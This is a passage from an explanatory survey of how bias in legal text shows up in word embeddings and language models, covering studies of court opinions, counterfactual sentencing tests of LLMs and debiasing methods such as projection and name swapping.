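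In *Sexism in the Judiciary*, Baker Gillis (2021) measured gender associations in a century of opinions from a collection of 6.7 million US state cases, split into five-year periods. Employment words were closer to male words than to female words in every period before 1980. After that, the difference stayed near zero, slightly favoring female words. The decline in the difference closely followed women's entry into the workforce, but any two trends that run steadily for a century will correlate, so this doesn't show that one caused the other.

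The link between men and careers vanished in Baker Gillis's study but survived in that of Matthews and colleagues, probably in part because they measured it differently. Matthews and colleagues measured career words against family words in a single score, which can stay high as long as female words remain close to "children" and "marriage". Baker Gillis measured employment alone and reported the raw difference instead of dividing it by the standard deviation. The safest reading is that recent opinions discuss women's jobs much more than old ones did, and still discuss women's families more than men's.

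An embedding can learn these associations from thousands of polite sentences about who asked for what and whether they got it. None of these associations require openly derogatory language about vulnerable groups. Henderson and colleagues argue that such language is probably absent from recent legal text, and they may well be right.

### Legislation and Swiss judgments

There is less evidence from outside the United States. In *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*, Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç (2022) measured and compared gender bias in embeddings trained on legal documents and legislation from different countries. They also tried to remove the bias.

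Associations in legislation need more careful reading than those in opinions. A statute rarely names anyone, so researchers must rely on words like "wife" and "she". Embeddings also record that two words appear together, but not how the sentence relates them. If "woman" lay close to "dismissal" in embeddings trained on a labour code, the reason might be a rule against dismissing pregnant workers.

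In *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2024) looked for social bias in 85,274 judgments written in German, French and Italian, but most of what they found was something else. They used the recorded outcomes of cases rather than embeddings. They translated a list of English terms that experts consider undesirable ways to describe people, then checked whether cases containing each term were dismissed more often than the 76% average.

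The French word for "victim", *victime*, appeared 3,928 times, and 80% of those appearances were in cases the court dismissed. A model trained to predict results learned to treat *victime* and the German *Opfer* as signs of dismissal, even in cases where the appeal had succeeded. Wehnert and colleagues concluded that this was a quirk of legal language, since "victim" is a neutral word in court. One likely explanation is that the facts of a criminal appeal often mention a victim, and the person appealing is the one who was convicted.

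Their other results support this conclusion. The German word for "housewife" was associated with success and the Italian one with dismissal, while the French word *arabe* was associated with dismissal and the German *Arabisch* with success. A real prejudice against housewives or Arabs should not reverse between languages. The researchers also used a lenient threshold, under which about one harmless word in ten would look suspicious by chance. Such quirks can still do harm, because if a model lowers an appeal's estimated chance of success when the facts include the word "victim", an actual victim who appeals gets a worse prediction for no good reason.

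### Separating an unequal society from a biased model

When a program finds that women fare badly in a set of court records, the result may reflect a real inequality or a bias in the program. In *Disentangling Societal Inequality from Model Biases*, Dutta, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two using 17,306 Indian divorce proceedings from 2012 to 2021. They replaced the parties' names with "husband" and "wife" and looked at ten unpleasant verbs, including "beat", "threaten" and "torture".

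An ordinary WEAT comparison gave a score close to zero, which would suggest almost perfect equality. This happened because "the husband tortured the wife" and "the wife tortured the husband" contain the same words, so both spouses end up equally close to "torture". Dutta and colleagues used a grammar tool to work out who did what to whom, and replaced each mention with one of four new words for male and female perpetrators and victims. In the new embeddings, the unpleasant verbs were closer to male than to female perpetrators, and closer to female than to male victims.

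They next used an existing language model that judges whether one sentence supports another. For each verb, they calculated a gap:

gap = share of sentences supporting "A man tortures a woman" − share supporting "A woman tortures a man"

To find out how much of the gender gap came from the model, the researchers swapped the genders in every sentence and ran it again. A neutral model should give the same gap with the opposite sign. Suppose the tested model gives 0.40 on the original sentences and −0.20 on the swapped ones. These sum to 0.20 instead of zero, so the model leans towards identifying men as the perpetrators. If the lean is the same in both runs, it adds 0.10 to each, and the records account for the remaining 0.30 of the original gap.

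The researchers averaged the size of this sum over the ten verbs. The model scored 0.269, where 0 is neutral and 2 is the worst. They then found sentences on which the model's predictions were inconsistent after a swap, labelled them by hand and retrained the model. Three rounds of 60 sentences cut the score to 0.103. With the corrected model, men were still the perpetrators more often for every verb except "misbehave". The average gap was 0.41 for verbs of physical harm and 0.19 for the others. The model's remaining bias is too small to explain a gap of 0.41, so the inequality is in the records themselves.

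The study distinguishes the model's effects from those of the court records very well, but it can't show whether the pattern in the records is equally present in Indian marriages. The program reads one sentence at a time, so it counts an accusation even if the next sentence denies it. Many unhappy couples also never go to court. According to research that Dutta and colleagues cite, India had almost three times as many separated women as divorced women in 2011. In a sample of women whose occupations the records mention, 32% had paid work, compared with 23% of Indian women generally.

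### How much the American results can support

The Indian study shows a weakness in the grant–deny test. In the sentence "The court granted Yeager's motion to dismiss Orozco's claim," both surnames are near "granted", but only Yeager has won. Matthews and colleagues didn't mark who had asked for what, and a surname in an opinion may also belong to a judge or appear in the title of an old case.

Even with that fixed, a difference in outcomes could have an ordinary cause. If Hispanic surnames appear more often in immigration appeals and most of those appeals fail, the embedding will place the names closer to "denied" even if no judge considered them. The difference could still be harmful, because the immigration rules or the lack of lawyers might be unfair. The embedding would then accurately reflect an unfair system, which calls for a different response from a stereotype.

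Word frequency can also create a spurious association. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, ran WEAT on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. The scores correlated with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation, but three of the correlations were in the opposite direction from the one expected. All five lost statistical significance once the researchers accounted for how often Black names appeared. Embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones, so Black names were scored as more negative where few Black people lived.

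Matthews and colleagues set a minimum frequency for their surnames, but they don't report matching the racial groups on frequency. Some of the racial effect could therefore be an artefact of frequency differences. Frequency can't explain every result, however, because male terms are probably more common than female terms in court opinions, yet they lay closer to unpleasant words.

The measured association also depends on the choice of words. When Baker Gillis combined two popular sets of word lists, she found that employment words leaned very slightly towards men. When she used only some of the words, they leaned very slightly towards women. Her own lists gave a much larger and more consistent effect, but she had built them from words that appear unusually often in sentences about men or about women, so finding that these words lie closer to one gender is partly circular.

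The link between men and careers is solid because Matthews and colleagues found it with both names and general terms, at every cutoff and in every area of law. The racial results on general sentiment are fairly convincing because separate teams found them in overlapping collections of opinions, although frequency may inflate them. The grant–deny results are suggestive at best. These results don't establish that a model built on the embeddings would treat people differently. Van Loon and colleagues cite earlier research that found that bias scores for embeddings don't meaningfully track bias in the applications that use them.

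### Economic power

All of these studies measure race, gender or similar personal traits. None of them tests whether embeddings favour insurers over claimants or landlords over tenants, although much of the legal record concerns such disputes. The likely reason is that race and gender are easier to study. Names give clues to both, and researchers already had word lists for them, while court opinions seldom mention how much money anyone has.

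Opinions usually identify the parties' roles, so a researcher could compare "insurer", "lender", "landlord" and "employer" with "claimant", "borrower", "tenant" and "employee". A plain WEAT would probably fail as it did for Indian divorces, because landlords and tenants appear in the same sentences. The researcher would have to mark who made each request. Even then, "insurer" could be close to "granted" simply because insurers settle the cases they expect to lose.

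### From word lists to prompts

WEAT doesn't suit current language models, because they represent the same word with different numbers in different sentences. Researchers first adapted the test by putting its words into simple sentences. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) used templates such as "he likes" or "she likes" followed by an attribute word, and compared the probabilities that a model assigned. Dutta and colleagues similarly asked BERT to fill in a blank. It gave "man" a probability of 0.71 as the one who guides a woman, and "woman" a probability of 0.36 as the one who guides a man.

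Researchers have since largely switched from measuring the positions of a model's word vectors to testing its outputs. In Stanford Law School's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), the law professor Julian Nyarko describes an early example. Nyarko and his co-authors adapted a well-known hiring experiment, in which researchers sent employers CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, by varying the name in prompts. The models' answers changed with the name. Since 2025, researchers auditing current models have mostly used this kind of counterfactual test, including for sentencing. They change one legally irrelevant fact and check whether the model's decision changes.

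This is a better way to find out whether a model treats people unequally, because it measures the answer a person would receive, but it is less useful for finding the source of the inequality. A model that gives Orozco worse advice than Yeager may have learned this from court opinions, news about crime or the later training that made it an assistant. Embeddings trained only on court opinions don't have that problem, so they remain useful for studying the opinions.

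## Decisions that change with wealth and status

Researchers have used counterfactual tests to check whether models' legal decisions depend on who the parties are. In a large test on Chinese criminal cases, the sentences that models gave defendants often changed with the defendant's wealth, though mostly in the poor defendant's favour.

### How the counterfactual test works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model sentences poor defendants differently from rich ones. The test has five steps:

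1. Take the facts of a real case, such as a burglary, and leave out the sentence that the court gave.
2. Make two copies. Add a line to one saying that the defendant has no savings, and a line to the other saying that the defendant has a million yuan (about $140,000).
3. Ask the model to act as the judge and give a sentence in months. Use a separate conversation for each copy, so that the model can't compare them.
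4. Compare the two sentences.
5. Repeat this with many other cases, because a model can give different answers even to identical prompts.

Here are some invented results for three cases:

| Case | A million yuan saved | No savings | Difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 36 months | 34 months | −0.056 |
| Assault | 12 months | 12 months | 0 |
| Robbery | 120 months | 110 months | −0.086 |

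Logarithms turn the differences into something close to percentages, so a long robbery sentence doesn't dominate the result. (Researchers add one month to each sentence first, because zero has no logarithm.) The average difference is −0.047, which means that defendants without savings get sentences about 4.6% shorter. Robbery brings a much longer sentence than assault, but this doesn't distort the average because the researcher compares each case only with itself. A regression does the same thing by giving each case its own baseline, called a fixed effect:

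ln(sentence + 1) = baseline for the case + *α* × (1 if no savings, 0 otherwise) + error

In this example *α* is −0.047.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gives the formal definition of fairness behind such tests, following a 2017 paper by Matt Kusner and colleagues. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every possible outcome *o*,

Pr(*Ŷₐ* = *o* | *Z* = *z*, *A* = *a*) = Pr(*Ŷₐ′* = *o* | *Z* = *z*, *A* = *a*)

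Here *A* is the protected trait, *Z* is all the other information the model has about the case, and *Ŷₐ* is the decision it would make if the trait were *a*. Both sides of the equation concern the same person, whose actual trait is *a*. The right-hand side describes the decision the model would have made if that person's trait were *a′* instead.

Changing only the savings mentioned in a case is a rough test of whether a defendant's wealth affects a model's sentencing. As *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) points out, swapping the text for one trait leaves unchanged any features that depend on that trait. For example, many courts give a shorter sentence to an offender who has compensated the victim, and a rich defendant is more likely to have done so. If only the savings change, both versions of the defendant have paid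 the same compensation. A model could pass this test and still give poor people longer sentences in practice, because it applies a neutrally worded rule to people in unequal positions.

### Sixteen models as Chinese judges

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, ran the test on 16 language models using 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They varied 65 characteristics, which they call labels, ranging from the defendant's gender and savings to the judge's religion and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The labels have 161 possible values in total, so the dataset, JudiFair, contains 1,100 × 161 = 177,100 versions of the case facts. For some labels, the researchers excluded crimes where the law makes the characteristic relevant. For example, they didn't vary a defendant's occupation in bribery cases, because holding public office is part of the crime.

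The researchers used the regression above, with a fixed effect for each judgment. They made 96 comparisons for each model, about ten of which would pass a 10% significance threshold by chance. Of the 15 models they ran with randomness set as low as possible, 14 had significantly more biases than chance would explain. Microsoft's Phi 4 had the most, with significant effects for 39 of the 65 labels.

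Hu and colleagues report that the defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models. Their appendix gives details for nine, and in eight of these, penniless defendants got shorter sentences. The table converts the published coefficients into percentages:

| Model | Defendant penniless | Victim penniless |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo | −12% | not significant |
| GLM 4 Flash | −11% | −8% |
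| Phi 4 | −6% | −6% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | −6% | −2% |
| GLM 4 | −5% | −5% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | −5% | not significant |
| Mistral Small 3 | −5% | −3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −2% | not significant |
| LFM 7B | +8% | +6% |

*Change in the offender's sentence, compared with a defendant or victim who has a million yuan saved.*

On a three-year sentence, 5% is a little under two months. The defendant effect may not all be bias, since a human judge might also show some sympathy to a thief with no money. The victim effect is harder to defend, because there is no obvious reason to punish an assault less when the victim was poor. The victim's wealth mattered in eight models, including two that aren't in the table, and six of the eight gave the offender a shorter sentence when the victim was penniless.

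### Did the models copy the courts?

Hu and colleagues' detailed results don't support well their claim that the models' biases tend to mirror those that earlier research found in real courts. One of their examples is that courts treat women more leniently, but of the nine models in the appendix that treated women differently, six gave them longer sentences.

Hu and colleagues' other example is household registration, the Chinese system that ties each person to an official home area. Earlier research found that Chinese courts punish migrants from the countryside more severely, and Hu and colleagues say that rural registration also tended to raise the models' sentences where it had an effect. However, they tested registration in another province, which is at best a rough proxy for being a rural migrant. It raised sentences in two models and lowered them in two others.

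The level of the court, a label unrelated to wealth or status, provides better evidence of copying. More serious cases usually go to higher courts, so a model trained on court records could learn to associate higher courts with longer sentences. All eleven models for which the appendix lists a significant effect gave sentences roughly 2% to 10% longer when a high court rather than a basic-level court heard the same case. These models seem to have learned a real pattern from the records and misapplied it to cases that differed only in the court.

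### Why a more accurate model might be more biased

The models whose predicted prison sentences were closer to the real ones also showed bias on more labels. This is to be expected because training that rewards a model for matching past judgments also rewards it for copying differences between groups, whether or not anyone can justify them. Suppose that judges gave men 24 months and women 20 months for the same offence. A model that gives everyone 22 months is always wrong by two months, while a model that gives men 24 and women 20 is never wrong.

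Another possible explanation is that noise produces both results. If a model's answers are erratic, they will be less accurate and its biases will be harder to detect. LFM 40B, the most erratic model, had by far the largest average error (111 months) and the fewest biased labels (12). In the published figures, the correlation between a model's average error and its number of biased labels is −0.70. Without LFM 40B, it is −0.42, which is too weak to be statistically significant with 14 models. The number of detectable biases also fell when the researchers increased the randomness of the models' answers, as would be expected if noise made biases harder to detect. A trade-off between accuracy and fairness is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

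Newer and larger models weren't significantly fairer. But all 16 models came out between January 2024 and January 2025, so they differed in age by a year at most.

The study has other limits. It covers one country and only criminal law, and most of the models were small or mid-sized ones that answer without extended reasoning. The one reasoning model from DeepSeek that the researchers tested wasn't clearly fairer. The models were also very inaccurate. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, an error that would matter much more to a defendant than a 5% wealth effect. The average error was 219% of the real sentence, which is possible only if the models often gave sentences that were far too long.

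### Models that work better for some groups

A model can also be unfair by being less reliable for some people than for others, which is a separate problem from bias in one direction. If the real sentence was 150 months for everyone, a model that predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women is biased, but its errors are the same size for both.

In *FairLex*, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) measured gaps in reliability using four collections of court cases. They trained small BERT-style models on each collection and compared F1 scores (out of 100) between groups. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

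| Cases | What the model predicted | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights (11,000) | Which rights a state had violated | Central and Eastern European states 70.2, other states 48.7 |
| US Supreme Court (9,262) | The topic of the case | Organisations as respondents 81.1, individuals 74.9 |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court (85,000) | Whether the court approved the request | Cases from Eastern Switzerland 73.6, from federal bodies 63.9 |
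| Chinese criminal courts (about 100,000) | The range the prison term fell in | Beijing 66.8, Sichuan 56.4 |

Only the American result compares types of party. The model did about six points better when the responding party was an organisation than when it was a person. But the model was only sorting cases by topic, so this doesn't show that it would favour organisations in a dispute.

Lack of data explains only some of these gaps. The least represented group had the worst score for only four of the ten characteristics that Chalkidis and colleagues examined. In the Swiss cases, public law, which covers most disputes between people and government bodies, had the most training cases, but the model scored only 56.9 on it, compared with 83.4 on criminal law. One likely reason is that Swiss criminal judgments are more uniform and so easier to predict.

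The researchers also tried four training methods meant to narrow such gaps, and none worked consistently. One method, Group DRO, gives extra weight to whichever group the model currently handles worst. When they applied it to the three languages of the Swiss judgments, the score for the worst-served language rose from 65.0 to 69.9. When they applied it to areas of law, the gaps narrowed, but the score for the worst-served area fell from 56.9 to 52.6 and the average fell from 69.4 to 57.5. Another method, adversarial removal, penalises a model for keeping information that reveals the group. For liberal and conservative US decisions, it halved an already small gap but cut the average score from 78.1 to 41.0.

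### Tests of models from 2026

More recent models look better on race and gender. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on invented cases in ten fields such as sentencing, insurance claims and lending. They made three kinds of change and counted how often the decision flipped:

- **Demographic:** swapping names or other signs of identity, such as "James Smith" for "Jamal Washington", flipped 2.2% of decisions.
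- **Prestige:** swapping credentials, such as a Harvard study for one from a community college, flipped 5.8%.
- **Framing:** restating the same fact, such as a 95% survival rate as a 5% death rate, flipped 5.0%.

Control edits that changed only punctuation or replaced a single word with a synonym flipped about 5% of decisions. Swapping names therefore had less effect than trivial rewording. Claude Opus 4.6 never changed its decision after a demographic swap.

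This is encouraging, but the test would miss many of the effects that Hu and colleagues found. Most of its decisions were between two options, such as whether to approve a loan, and an effect the size of a 5% change in a prison sentence wouldn't flip them. The samples were also small, with ten cases per model for each field and type of change. When Basu and Chakraborty used details from real American defendants, GPT-5.2 changed its decisions more often than the models had on the invented cases.

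Prestige flipped decisions most often in finance (22.6%) and hiring (10.9%). In criminal justice it flipped only 2.8%. Some of these flips may be reasonable. An investor has some grounds for trusting a bank's leading analyst more than an anonymous blog, even when both cite the same figures. It's harder to justify a model's preference for a job applicant from a more famous university when the applications are otherwise identical.

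### Disputes with companies and agencies

Criminal sentencing is a poor guide to how models treat disputes that favor repeat players, such as an insured person's claim against an insurer. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, ran a small test that is closer to those disputes. Five models from 2025 decided how much a company should pay employees who had suffered discrimination. The test varied whether the company was ordinary or prestigious and kept the other facts the same.

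Every model made the prestigious company pay more. ChatGPT 5 Thinking raised the award from $13.9 million to $21.8 million, and Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it from $24.3 million to $74.5 million. Liu cites earlier research in which human decisions differed by a factor of about three, so most of the models showed a smaller effect than people did.

These models didn't favour the more powerful party, at least in the size of the award. However, a company's prestige may be relevant, because employees of a prestigious firm may have lost higher salaries, and American juries can consider a company's wealth when they set damages meant to punish it. Liu ran each version only ten times per model, and the answers varied widely, with Gemini's awards ranging from $20 million to $325 million.

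Immigration decisions pit an individual against a government agency. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) had GPT models choose between applicants and found that they favoured people from Germany and France over people from Poland. The applicant's gender made no difference. These were older models. The experiment compared applicants with each other, so it can't show whether the models favour the agency or the applicant.

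To test whether a model favours companies, a researcher would need a dispute in which the law is the same for both sides, such as a disagreement between neighbours about where their boundary lies. A dispute between a landlord and a tenant would work less well because they have different duties, so swapping them changes the legal answer. In the boundary dispute, the researcher could make one neighbour a property company and the other a retired teacher, then swap them and keep the evidence the same. If the company won more often whichever side it was on, the model would be favouring it.

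### How much of this comes from legal text?

None of these experiments can show where a model learned its bias. Some of the effects in *LLMs on Trial* are unlikely to come straight from court records. Chinese judgments seldom mention sexual orientation or personal details about the judge, yet both affected the models' sentences. In the appendix, six models gave longer sentences when the judge was penniless and three gave shorter ones, including LFM 7B, which cut the sentence by 40%. Some models may simply have been reacting to an odd statement in the prompt. A researcher could check this by adding an equally odd fact, such as the judge's shoe size.

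Deroy and Maity (2023), in *Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries*, counted words for men and women in 100 UK Supreme Court judgments and in summaries of them. Summaries by human experts kept about 9.1% of both kinds of word. With one prompt, ChatGPT's summaries kept 5.2% of the words for men and 6.3% of those for women. Because the human summaries showed no such difference, it probably came from the model and not from the judgments. The counts can't show what in the model's training caused it, and Deroy and Maity left that question open.

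The best way to measure the effect of legal text would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes it. Open training data such as the Common Pile makes this possible. Researchers would train one model on the full dataset and the other on a version with the legal text replaced by the same amount of other writing. They would then give both models the same assistant training and the same counterfactual test. If being penniless shortened sentences by 6% in the model with legal text and by 4% in the model without it, the legal text would account for two of the six percentage points.

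Removing the court opinions wouldn't be enough, because ordinary web pages also describe cases and verdicts. The researchers would need a topic classifier, like the one Wettig and colleagues built, to find those pages. They would also have to train each version several times, because models trained on the same data can still differ by chance. The model without legal text would know less law and would probably give noisier answers, so they should compare the sizes of the effects rather than how many are statistically significant.

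The experiment would be more informative with a third model, trained on the same judgments but with details such as the parties' names and occupations shuffled at random between cases. Shuffling would keep the amount of legal language the same but remove the link between who the parties were and how the court treated them. If the third model were only as biased as the one trained without legal text, that link would be the likely cause of the bias. If it were as biased as the model trained on the original judgments, the cause would more likely be something else about legal writing.

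## What debiasing methods remove and what they leave

Developers can try to remove a bias from the training text, from the numbers that represent words, or from the trained model. These methods work best on a link between a group of people and an outcome, such as Hispanic surnames and "denied". They do much less about rules that favour one side regardless of who the parties are.

### Subtracting a gender direction

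The best-known method for word embeddings, which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016, treats gender as a direction. In its simplest form, the researcher subtracts the list of numbers for "he" from the list for "she" and rescales the result to length 1. Call this direction *g*. If a word's list *w* also has length 1, its gender component is *w·g*, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding them up. A negative component means that the word leans towards "he". The method subtracts this component and rescales what is left:

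*w′* = (*w* − (*w·g*)*g*) / |*w* − (*w·g*)*g*|

In an invented example with two numbers per word, "he" is (−0.6, 0.8), "she" is (0.6, 0.8) and "burglary" is (−0.28, 0.96). Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (1.2, 0), which rescales to the gender direction *g*, (1, 0). The gender component of "burglary" is −0.28. Removing it leaves (0, 0.96), which rescales to (0, 1).

| "Burglary" | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" |
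|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| After | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The full method calculates the direction from ten pairs of words instead of one and leaves alone words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. It also adjusts pairs such as "he" and "she" so that both are equally close to every neutral word.

Sevim and colleagues applied this debiasing method to legal embeddings, including a set they had trained on 327,248 documents, mostly legislation, from the UK, the EU, Canada, Australia and Japan. They measured the gender components of 57 words related to crime. In Law2Vec, an older set of legal embeddings, "burglary" had the component furthest from zero, at −0.23. In their own set it was "disregard", at −0.15. After debiasing, the largest component of any crime word in Law2Vec was about 0.00000003.

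That number is weak evidence of success, because the formula guarantees a result of zero apart from rounding. Sevim and colleagues also ran a more useful check of whether the embeddings still worked. They used them to label parts of speech and to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, and concluded that the embeddings had kept the words' meanings.

Their summary score for crime words also ignores the signs of the components and averages only their sizes. A corpus in which every crime word leans towards men can therefore get the same score as one in which half of them lean towards women.

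### Why the associations are recoverable

Sevim and colleagues' embeddings have 300 numbers per word, so removing one direction leaves 299 others. Words that share a stereotype also tend to share other contexts. For example, "nurse" is close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and subtracting the gender component from all four leaves them close together.

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed this in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), using general rather than legal embeddings. They took the 500 words that leaned furthest towards men before debiasing and the 500 that leaned furthest towards women. A standard clustering program, given no information about gender, then sorted the debiased versions into two groups. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A model built on the debiased embeddings could therefore still learn to treat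 the two sets of words differently.

Debiasing also requires someone to decide which words should be neutral. This is harder in law than in most fields because many legal rules are about sex or gender. A search tool for employment law should probably keep the link between "maternity" and women, but it isn't obvious whether "dependant" or "caregiver" should be treated as neutral.

### Retraining a legal model

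Projection doesn't apply directly to current language models, because the numbers representing a word depend on the sentence it appears in. In *Measuring and mitigating gender bias in legal contextualized language models*, Bozdag, Sevim and Koç (2024) put crime words from an FBI database into sentence templates and measured how strongly BERT-based models linked the crimes to one gender. To reduce the link, they trained the models further on text from the European Court of Human Rights.

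Bozdag, Sevim and Koç then ran the retrained models on the LexGLUE tests to confirm that the extra training hadn't damaged their general handling of legal language. This check matters because the adversarial method that Chalkidis and colleagues tried on US cases nearly halved accuracy. Bozdag and colleagues also proposed subtracting a penalty for gender bias from a model's test scores, so that a biased model would rank lower even if its answers were otherwise good.

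The right target is debatable. Men commit most burglaries, so "he" is a sensible prediction in a sentence about a burglar. But a program that summarises a police report shouldn't guess the suspect's gender from the offence, so an even split is better for that use. The test also covers only crime, so a model could pass it and still suggest lower damages for injured women than for injured men.

### Swapping names and genders

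Another approach is to change the training text by adding a copy of each opinion with the names swapped, so that if Orozco loses a motion in the original, Yeager loses it in the copy. Developers can do the same with "he" and "she". The two names then appear as often as each other beside "granted", and likewise beside "denied". Dutta and colleagues used a related technique when they retrained a model on Indian divorce records.

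Removing or swapping names is awkward in court opinions because names are part of the legal content. Henderson and colleagues chose not to strip names from the Pile of Law partly for this reason. If a program blanks out the names in a sentence about what Justice Warren wrote in *Brown*, the reader can't tell which case it refers to. A careless swap is worse because it creates a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

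Some cases are also about the trait the developer wants to swap. In a swapped copy of *Dred Scott*, the US Supreme Court would deny citizenship to the descendants of white settlers. A model trained on both versions would learn that the Court had treated everyone alike. The developer would have to find and leave out such cases, which are the ones where group membership mattered most.

### Filtering out offensive law

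Deleting the worst documents may not be a simple fix. Dropping old opinions by date did little to reduce the associations that Matthews and colleagues measured, and the automatic toxicity filters that Henderson and colleagues tried rated *Loving* as more toxic than *Dred Scott*.

In US Supreme Court opinions on civil rights, the share of sentences the filters rated as toxic rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when the Court was striking down segregation. Many of those opinions probably quoted racist laws in order to reject them, as *Loving* did, so a filter could remove them too.

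The scores also depend on how much text the filter processes. Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that one filter had rated most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each. The scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points. Some of this drop may be correct, since the surrounding sentences can show that a judge was quoting somebody, but scores also fell for passages that were plainly offensive in context.

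A perfect filter for offensive language would still miss most of what earlier sections described. Professional rules forbid judges and lawyers from using slurs but generally permit language that reflects less obvious prejudice. Henderson and colleagues note that some lawyers even feel obliged to use a stereotype when it could help their client, for instance in an immigration case or when defending someone accused of sexual assault. The filter would also miss a one-sided rule about leases, because the rule contains no offensive words.

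### Knowing a rule and endorsing it

Henderson and colleagues object to filtering mainly because a legal model's training data has to cover unjust regimes. *Brown* and *Loving* still bind American courts, and neither makes much sense to a reader who doesn't know what segregation laws required. A model trained without that background would also be of little use to a historian, or to a lawyer arguing that a modern rule repeats an old one.

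People who favour filtering worry that a model trained on *Dred Scott* will absorb its view of Black people. The natural reply is that a model can know a rule without endorsing it, as a history teacher does. But a teacher chooses to condemn the decision, whereas pretraining only rewards a model for predicting the next token, so it is unclear whether a model trained this way would separate knowing a rule from endorsing it.

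Training probably teaches a model, up to a point, to keep track of who is writing and when, because the best prediction for an 1857 opinion differs from the best prediction for a 1967 one. The later training that turns the model into an assistant favours some of those voices over others. This should work well for *Dred Scott*, because thousands of later texts condemn the decision and the people who evaluate the assistant would notice if it agreed with the Court.

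Henderson and colleagues identified one way it can fail. Some models of the time could process only 512 tokens at once. If a long racist quotation filled most of that space, the model would train on it as though the judge had written it in earnest. Current models process far longer passages, so the quotation is much more likely to appear together with the court's rejection of it. A longer window helps less when the rejection is in a separate document.

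Knowing about a pattern and acting on it may also be harder to separate when nobody has stated the pattern as a rule, because no text labels it as a mistake. No judge ever wrote that claims by people named Orozco tend to fail, so no later court could repudiate the idea. The same is true of the habit of describing disputes from the insurer's point of view.

### Adding dissents and under-represented courts

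Adding text to the training data avoids the loss of knowledge that filtering causes. Dissents are an obvious choice because they contain reasons for the losing side that the majority may have ignored. In *Plessy*, Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, argued that the Constitution did not permit a state to separate railway passengers by race, and his reasoning now looks far better than the majority's.

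Dissenting judges don't reliably side with the weak. When the Supreme Court upheld a minimum wage for women in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), the four dissenters wanted to strike it down. Giving every dissent extra weight would therefore strengthen arguments both for and against the weak. It could also make a model more likely to state a losing argument as current law, which would be a serious error in legal advice.

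Decisions from tribal courts or from appeals by people without lawyers would add reasoning that is otherwise scarce. But they would not change the binding law in other courts, and a developer would need to mark where each decision applies. Giving decisions extra weight in training also can't add reasoning from cases in which no judge wrote an opinion.

### Debiasing the texts that judges consult

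American judges face a similar problem when they interpret old statutes. Some now use corpus linguistics, which means searching a large collection of texts to see how people ordinarily used a word. One popular collection, the Corpus of Historical American English, has about 115,000 texts from 1810 to 2009, including novels, magazines and newspapers.

*Hidden Bias in Empirical Textualism* (Jennejohn, Nelson and Núñez, 2021) used word embeddings to measure how closely occupations and adjectives in this collection were tied to men or women. It found gender bias in every part of the collection, though the bias was generally weaker in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. Texts by women were biased too, though slightly less so in their adjectives.

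The gender associations of individual words also changed. "Modest" was at first associated with women but became neutral or slightly male. A judge who tried to correct for the old association when reading a recent text would therefore introduce an error.

Bias of this kind is irrelevant to many legal questions. It is unlikely to affect whether "vehicle" includes a bicycle, for instance. It could matter a great deal to the meaning of "spouse" in a tax law from the 1950s. Jennejohn and colleagues consider three remedies and find a problem with each:

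- **Rebuild the collection.** Nobody knows how to assemble texts that are free of bias, and choosing some over others makes the collection unrepresentative in new ways. It also gives the compiler influence over what the law means.
- **Let judges correct for bias themselves.** Judges turned to corpus searches to rely less on intuition, and this would bring intuition back.
- **Use debiasing software.** Few judges could check it, so the parties would have to hire experts, and only wealthier litigants could afford them.

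The last of these could give repeat players a new advantage while removing an old bias. Jennejohn and colleagues therefore prioritize transparency about bias and want more research before courts rely further on the method.

Jennejohn and colleagues themselves ask what would be left of ordinary meaning once the bias was gone, a problem that better software can't solve. If the legal question is what ordinary people understood "spouse" to mean in 1954, the prejudices of 1954 are part of the answer, and a debiased collection of texts would give a wrong one. A judge who dislikes the 1954 meaning disagrees with the theory that the old meaning should govern.

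### An eviction rule that survives debiasing

Suppose a state lets landlords end a monthly tenancy with 30 days' notice and no reason, and 100 tenants contest their notices in court. In 80 cases, the landlord has a typically white surname and the tenant a typically Hispanic one. In the other 20, the surnames are reversed. Landlords win 90% of the cases in each group. People with white surnames therefore win 74 cases, 72 as landlords and two as tenants, while people with Hispanic surnames win 26.

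A developer now adds a copy of every case with the two surnames exchanged:

| Share of cases won by | Original 100 cases | With swapped copies |
|---|---|---|
| People with white surnames | 74% | 50% |
| People with Hispanic surnames | 26% | 50% |
| Landlords | 90% | 90% |

Swapping the names is worthwhile because a surname has no bearing on whether a notice is valid. Training on the larger set would give a model no basis for favouring Yeager over Orozco, and the model could pass any counterfactual test that varied only their names. It would still predict that almost every tenant will lose, and it would be right, because the landlord's advantage comes from the rule that a landlord needs no reason to give notice.

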